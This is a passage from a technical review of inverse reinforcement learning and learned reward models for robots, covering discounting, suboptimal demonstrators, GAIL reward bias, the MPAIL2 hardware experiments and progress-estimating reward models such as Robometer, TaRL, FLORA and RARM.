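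Many people may not have a constant discount factor. Behavioural scientists often find that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym, with k = 1. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. The next day, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

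A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator with exponential discounting can explain this only if buying a membership has a reward of zero or more. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. Skalse and Abate show that when demonstrators discount in any other way, IRL generally cannot recover enough of the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even if it models their discounting correctly.

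### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

In 2026, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaced the model of the demonstrator with a weaker assumption. For each demonstrator, the engineer specifies an upper limit on how far that person's average return falls short of the best possible under the true reward. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit.

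Suppose the operator now always takes the hall, and the engineer measures rewards in seconds. If the engineer assumes she is optimal, the penalty for the passage must be at least 4 seconds, which excludes the true value of zero. If the engineer assumes only that she loses at most 5 seconds per trip, the penalty must be at least −1, where a negative penalty means she likes narrow passages. A second operator uses the passage and loses at most 1 second, so the penalty is at most 5. A third uses a different passage that saves only 1 second, and also loses at most 1, so the penalty is at most 2. The possible range is now −1 to 2, which includes the true value.

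Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible rewards. The paper proves that if the demonstrators, or a mixture of them, come close to the truly optimal policy and their limits are small, then that policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. It proves the same result for demonstrators who are all far from optimal, provided that every badly wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit.

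A test of the second case used a grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The method chose the reward from the set under which the demonstrators beat a poor baseline policy by the most. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favours whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored most of the portals.

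The gain depends on the declared limits. If the engineer had declared that the first operator loses at most 3 seconds, the penalty would have to be at least 1, and the true reward would be excluded again. Limits that are too loose exclude almost nothing. When nobody knows the right limits, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, but they have no guarantee for limits chosen this way.

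## Learned rewards on physical robots (2018 to 2026)

Adversarial methods improve a reward by having a robot practise against it, which is quick and easy only in a simulator. On a physical robot, each attempt takes several seconds, and somebody has to put the objects back afterwards. Most work on adversarial rewards therefore stayed in simulation after guided cost learning's PR2 experiments in 2016. Researchers have since brought learned rewards back to physical robots in two ways. Some have reduced the number of attempts that IRL needs, while others train a reward model in advance on large collections of videos or robot data, then use it to guide ordinary reinforcement learning.

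### Long practice and biased rewards

GAIL may need 25 million steps of practice, or about two weeks of continuous motion on a physical robot. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that replacing TRPO with proximal policy optimisation can reduce this to about 10 million steps, which is still almost six days. Both optimisers learn only from the latest runs. The reward also changes after every batch of runs, so the policy has to keep adapting, and training can become unstable.

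Another problem is that the sign of the reward can matter as much as its content. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so if a run ends when the robot succeeds, the robot gives up reward by finishing quickly.

Suppose the charging robot has a third command, reverse, which takes it from the doorway back to the hall, and its runs end at the charger. The expert drives straight there. The learner drives to the doorway, reverses into the hall, then drives to the charger. Driving from the hall makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. Driving from the doorway makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the learner's, so the discriminator outputs 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. Reversing earns nothing because the expert never does it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot earns 2.44 in total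 on the detour and 1.78 on the direct route, because on the detour it collects the reward for driving from the hall twice.

Some versions of GAIL use log D instead, which is never positive and so favours ending the run early. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it is mostly negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy. The robot may then learn to end its runs as soon as possible. Kostrikov and colleagues reached about a third of the expert's score in Hopper with GAIL's positive reward, even though the discriminator was untrained.

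They fix this by learning a reward for the state after a run ends. They add a marker to the state, which switches to 1 when the run ends, and let the discriminator score this final state like any other. They tested this on a simulated arm, with demonstrations from people wearing virtual reality headsets. The arm learned quickly with the marker, while GAIL's reward without it failed completely even with 600 demonstrations.

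Discriminator-actor-critic reduces the amount of practice needed by storing every transition in a replay buffer and training both the policy and the discriminator on the stored data. In principle, old transitions need importance weights, as in guided cost learning, but the method worked well without them. On average, it cut the number of practice steps to about a tenth. Reusing old data may make the learned rewards transfer less well, since AIRL rewards learned with soft actor-critic, which also reuses old data, transferred poorly.

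### Expert states and non-adversarial matching

IRL turns the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert into a series of harder ones, because the learner has to search for good behaviour again whenever the reward changes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that in the worst case the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, in a maze with 30 junctions in a row and two exits at each, where only one sequence of turns reaches the goal, a learner that always starts at the entrance may have to try about a billion sequences.

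Their solution is to start the learner in states taken from the demonstrations. If it starts at the last junction, it has only two exits to try. Once it knows that turn, it can start one junction earlier, and it needs at most 60 attempts in all. But the learner gets little practice in places the expert never visited, and an early mistake may take it there. The bound on its shortfall therefore grows with the square of the task's length, while the bound for ordinary IRL grows only in proportion to the length. A compromise is to mix these starts with ordinary ones. In simulation, the mixed method found good policies significantly faster than a strong adversarial baseline on four of five tasks.

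A physical robot cannot be reset to the middle of a demonstration with every object already in place. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, and *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as impractical for real robots. That paper and *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) instead add the expert's transitions to the learner's replay buffer, so the learner can learn that the expert's states are valuable before reaching them. Both papers report much faster learning in simulation, but the demonstrations must include the expert's actions.

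Other researchers have tried to avoid training the reward and policy against each other. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) returns to the 2004 idea of matching feature expectations. Its policy learns to match the expert's successor features, which are feature expectations from a given state and action onwards, and a neural network learns the features. The method does not optimise an explicit reward, so it is mainly a way to match the expert. *f-IRL* (2020), by contrast, returns a fixed reward, which it can also learn from a distribution of states that the engineer specifies.

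Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, learn a reward without practice. They first clone the expert with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. The network learns which way to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. In the maximum entropy model, this is also the direction in which Q increases, because log π equals (Q − V)/λ and V does not depend on the action. The method then recovers Q, V and the reward in turn. On four benchmarks, it trained two to three times faster than the fastest alternative in most settings.

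The method uses a separate step to estimate the function of the state that the expert's actions leave undetermined. Cao and colleagues' proof implies that this estimate requires further assumptions.

### MPAIL2: learning a reward on the robot

Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Planning from Observation and Interaction*, brought adversarial IRL to physical robot arms with a system called MPAIL2. To their knowledge, it is the first to do IRL from observations alone, entirely in the real world and from scratch. The demonstrations contain camera images and readings from the arm's joints and gripper, but not the operator's commands. The robot gets no other reward or success signal, and none of its networks has any earlier training. There are five of them:

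- The encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, a list of 512 numbers.
- The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- The reward network scores a pair of successive latent states.
- The value network estimates the return beyond the end of a plan.
- The policy network proposes plans of seven actions.

The robot plans seven actions ahead and makes a new plan for every action, about ten times a second. It considers 512 plans, of which about 5% come from the policy and the rest are random variations on its previous plan. For each one, the dynamics model predicts the latent states, and the system adds up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the final state. It keeps the best 64 plans, generates new ones around their weighted average, and repeats this five times. The robot then carries out the first action of the resulting plan.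 Because seven actions cover only about 0.7 seconds, the value network has to estimate all later rewards.

The planner tries random actions, so the reward has to be accurate well away from the expert's behaviour. MPAIL2 trains the reward to be high on the demonstrations and low on all the robot's runs so far, not only the latest ones. A penalty on the reward's slope stops the reward from changing too abruptly between the two.

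The encoder and the dynamics model learn only to predict what happens next. When Han and colleagues also trained the encoder on the reward and value losses, the latent states of the demonstrations shrank to almost a single point for part of training in four of five simulated runs. The reward could then no longer distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, and the average number of successes per run fell from 244 to 100.

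Planning helps while the reward is still changing, because the planner uses a new reward immediately, whereas the policy network needs many updates to adapt to it. Early in training on simulated block pushing, the planner's success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of the policy alone. Late in training, when the reward had stabilized, the policy did better in four of the five runs.

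### Blocks and mugs

The hardware tests used two makes of robot arm and three tasks. In block pushing, the arm had to push a cube across a line. In pick-and-place, it had to grasp a block, lift it and put it down beyond a line. In the third task, it had to put a mug on a plate, with the mug and plate starting in random positions. Operators recorded 10 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 15 for the third. The table gives success rates over 50 trials per checkpoint, spread over three training runs. The last row shows results for a version whose demonstrations contained only images from the table camera.

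| Task | MPAIL2, last checkpoint | MPAIL2, best checkpoint | Without planning, best | Behavioural cloning, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 62% | 100% | 64% | 94% |
| Pick-and-place | 68% | 82% | 16% | 12% |
| Mug on plate | 35% | 55% | 4% | 34% |
| Block pushing, table camera only | 59% | 63% | 29% | 26% |

The robot began to succeed consistently within 40 minutes. A full run, including resets and computation, took about 90 minutes for block pushing and 70 for pick-and-place. The best pick-and-place checkpoint came after about 140 attempts.

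The gap between the best and last checkpoints matters because an engineer can find the best one only by testing many. At the last checkpoint, behavioural cloning was far better than MPAIL2 at block pushing and about equal on the mug, although it had the operators' actions to learn from. MPAIL2's advantage was clearest in pick-and-place. When the cloned policy missed the block, it often finished the motion with an empty gripper, while MPAIL2 often went back and tried again.

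Neither a version close to discriminator-actor-critic nor RLPD, a reinforcement learning method that received rewards and the operators' actions, ever succeeded on hardware. Han and colleagues note that RLPD usually starts with a pre-trained visual encoder and might improve with more practice. They left AIRL out of the hardware tests because their version of it learned so little in simulation, where it peaked at 16% on block pushing from images and never succeeded at pick-and-place. That version was MPAIL2 without planning, the dynamics model or old data, so its failure is better evidence against learning only from recent runs than against AIRL's way of separating reward from value.

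They also examined the learned reward itself, comparing in simulation a reward on successive states with one on states and actions. Early in training, both ranked the robot's attempts roughly by their true return. Late in training, the correlation with true return was 0.27 for the reward on successive states and zero for the other, probably because the robot was making expert-like movements even in attempts that failed. On the real robot, attempts with a higher average reward tended to leave the cube closer to its goal. But untrained reward networks produced correlations of similar size, in either direction, because almost any function of the table image depends on where the cube is. Training reliably made the direction correct, but the size of the correlation is not evidence that the reward is good.

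### A new task with new demonstrations

To test transfer, Han and colleagues trained the robot to push the block one way, then supplied new demonstrations of pushing it the opposite way and continued training from the weights of all five networks. Success peaked at 90% after about 60 attempts, compared with 88% after about 140 when training started from scratch. By the last checkpoint, success had fallen to 64% with transfer and 80% from scratch. In a similar pick-and-place test, success peaked at 94% with transfer and 53% from scratch, but fell to 47% and 43% by the last checkpoint.

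This test differs from those in simulation, where researchers had frozen the learned reward and re-optimised a policy against it. Here the reward had to keep learning from the new demonstrations, because the old reward favoured pushing the block the wrong way. In a further experiment, only the encoder and the dynamics model kept their weights, and the reward, value and policy networks were trained from scratch. This worked about as well, which suggests that the robot reused its knowledge of how the arm and block move but relearned what to do with them.

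### Reward models that measure progress

The other approach is to train a reward model once and reuse it. XIRL, which Kevin Zakka and colleagues published in 2021, did this across different bodies. They used videos of differently shaped agents doing the same task to train a network that maps each image to a point, so that matching stages of the task lie close together. Going from a frame in one video to the nearest frame in another, and then to the nearest frame back in the first, should lead back to the starting frame. The reward is higher the closer the current image is to the end of the task. The reward does not depend on actions, so a robot does not need the same controls as the demonstrator. It also worked for bodies not in the training videos and with videos of people as demonstrations, but the robots that learned from it were simulated.

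*TaRL* (Wu, Chang et al., 2026) points out two weaknesses of rewards based on distance to a goal image. The image is often unavailable, and the distance may hardly change from one frame to the next. *ReWiND* (2025) avoids both by predicting progress directly. Its model takes the video so far and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and estimates how much of the task is complete. In a successful video of T frames, the training label for frame t is t/T, so nobody has to label the frames by hand.

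If all the training videos showed successes, a model could do well just by raising its progress estimate over time. ReWiND therefore plays some videos forwards to a random frame and then backwards, which resembles a robot undoing its own work. If a 100-frame video reverses at frame 60, the correct estimate after 20 frames of rewinding is 0.4. The written instruction lets an engineer apply the model to a new task without recording demonstrations of that task. However, *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that ReWiND still needs demonstrations of 20 tasks in the target environment.

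A rewound video of a success does not look much like a real failure, such as a cup tipping over, so later models also learn from real failures. RoboReward and Robometer both build on vision-language models pretrained on large amounts of images and text. RoboReward gives discrete scores, while Robometer estimates progress at every frame and also learns from comparisons between successful, mediocre and failed attempts by many kinds of robot.

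*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested the reward model Robometer on a robot arm. They used reinforcement learning to improve π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, on three tasks. The reward combined Robometer's progress estimates with a person's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded. Robometer stayed fixed throughout, and they ran 20 trials per task at the end.

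Without extra training, Robometer led to success rates of 80% for taking a lid off a pot and 35% for pouring, but optimising its reward lowered the success rate for stacking cups from the original policy's 45% to 5%. Robometer had estimated about 50% progress before any cup moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. In one failed attempt to pour, its estimate rose to 77% from the motion of the cup alone. Frozen rewards had failed in much the same way in simulation.

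### Choosing which failures to collect

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then asked which examples of failure would correct such errors most cheaply. They adapted Robometer with data from four sources, keeping the successful demonstrations the same:

- An operator guided the arm through a failure by hand, put the objects back, and replayed the motion for the camera.
- The policy π₀ attempted the task by itself, and people labelled the results.
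- A person failed at the task with their own hands, with no robot present.
- A program generated failures in a simulated copy of the scene and labelled them automatically.

The average success rate rose from 40% with the original Robometer to between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. Guiding the arm by hand gave the best average but also required the most resources. Each average covers 60 trials, so the best and worst sources differ by eight successes, which could easily be chance. The improvement from human videos suggests that a robot's reward model can learn to recognize failure from examples involving a different body.

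Collecting more data from the low-effort sources helped only up to a point. The study also used 250 recorded attempts by two other robot policies to test how well each reward model ranked good and bad attempts. These ranking scores only loosely predicted the success of reinforcement learning. In the pouring example, the model adapted with simulated failures gave estimates close to the original Robometer's, but the robot trained with it poured successfully in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the robot trained with the original.

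### Touch, moving points and a single reference

Because a camera cannot show whether a grasp is firm, TaRL predicts progress from sensors on the gripper's fingers, which measure how contact deforms their surface. Wu and colleagues trained it in much the same way as ReWiND but added failed attempts, for which the target progress was zero throughout. Before each prediction, they divide the readings by the largest one in the sequence, so that the reward depends on the pattern of contact rather than the absolute force.

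For each task in simulation, they learned a reward from 200 successful and 800 failed attempts with the object in one position, then froze it and trained policies with the object elsewhere. The success rate for threading a nut rose from 34% to 56%. On a real robot, the success rate for picking up a cube rose from 37% to 97%. A reward learned from placing a box also helped a policy learn to place a can. Touch readings are similar wherever an object is, which probably explains why the reward works well in new positions.

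FLORA, by Xu and colleagues, learns a reward from five demonstrations. It finds the gripper, the object and the target in the image, tracks points on them in three dimensions, and expresses their motion relative to the objects. A language model writes a short program that turns this motion into a progress score, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in the program to fit the demonstrations. The tracked points should still move in much the same way relative to one another when the background or the camera changes. In three tests on a real arm, the same reward worked without retraining after changes to the object's position, the viewpoint or the object itself.

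Using progress estimates as rewards can discourage a robot from finishing its task, as GAIL's positive reward can. If the robot receives its estimated progress as a reward at every step and success ends the run, staying at 0.9 forever yields a return of 90 with a discount factor of 0.99. Finishing is better only if the success reward is greater than about 89. Time limits reduce the problem but do not remove it.

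FLORA treats the progress score as a potential and uses the shaping formula from 1999, so that hovering incurs a small penalty at each step. But the total depends only on the first and last potentials, so a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the end earns nearly the same as one that never touched it. FLORA therefore divides progress into levels and lets the robot keep credit for each level it has reached. Xu and colleagues report that this addition preserves the optimal policy.

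*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the robot only when its progress reaches a new maximum. The model compares five-frame clips and was trained on ordinary videos with no robots or progress labels. For a new task, it needs one successful demonstration. It finds the part of the demonstration that best matches the robot's latest clip, and gives a reward only if the match is good enough and further along than before. In a cloth-folding task, the total reward for one failed attempt was half that for a successful attempt, compared with 88% for Robometer under a similar rule. Without the match-quality check, the failed attempt received nearly twice as much reward as the successful one.

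On a two-armed robot, the team again used reinforcement learning to improve π₀. After 30 practice attempts, the robot picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 trials when trained with RARM's reward and in 9 of 30 when rewarded only for success. For passing an object from one arm to the other, the figures were 14 and 5.

### What each approach reuses

The table compares what each system kept when the setting changed, and what it cost to learn.

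| System | What stays the same | What changes | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | Encoder and dynamics model | Direction or task, with new demonstrations | 10 to 15 demonstrations and over an hour on the robot per task |
| Robometer, adapted | Reward model | Policy that learns from it | Large-scale pre-training, then 5 to 10 extra attempts per task |
| TaRL | Reward model | Object's position, or box to can | 1,000 simulated attempts per task |
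| FLORA | Reward program | Position, viewpoint or object | 5 demonstrations |
| RARM | Clip comparison model | Task, with one new demonstration | Ordinary videos, then 1 demonstration per task |

FLORA uses five demonstrations, not counting the data used to train the image models and language model it relies on. Robometer also takes longer to adapt than the number of attempts suggests, since Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning models of this kind takes around eight hours on one graphics processor. MPAIL2 has only about 7 million parameters and no pre-training, but it needs a robot that can safely make many mistakes.

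The systems also learn different things from demonstrations. MPAIL2 has to infer the whole goal because the robot receives no other reward. TaRL and FLORA add their learned rewards to a reward that already identifies success, as do RARM's simulated tests and the experiments with Robometer. If the learned part is pure potential shaping, it can make learning much faster but cannot change the optimal policy. Because the existing reward defines success, a frozen learned reward is much safer to reuse, but these results are weaker evidence that demonstrations alone can identify a goal.

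None of the hardware tests reused a learned reward on a robot with altered mechanics, as AIRL's simulated ant experiment did. The objects, positions, cameras and tasks changed, but each arm kept the same motors and joints.
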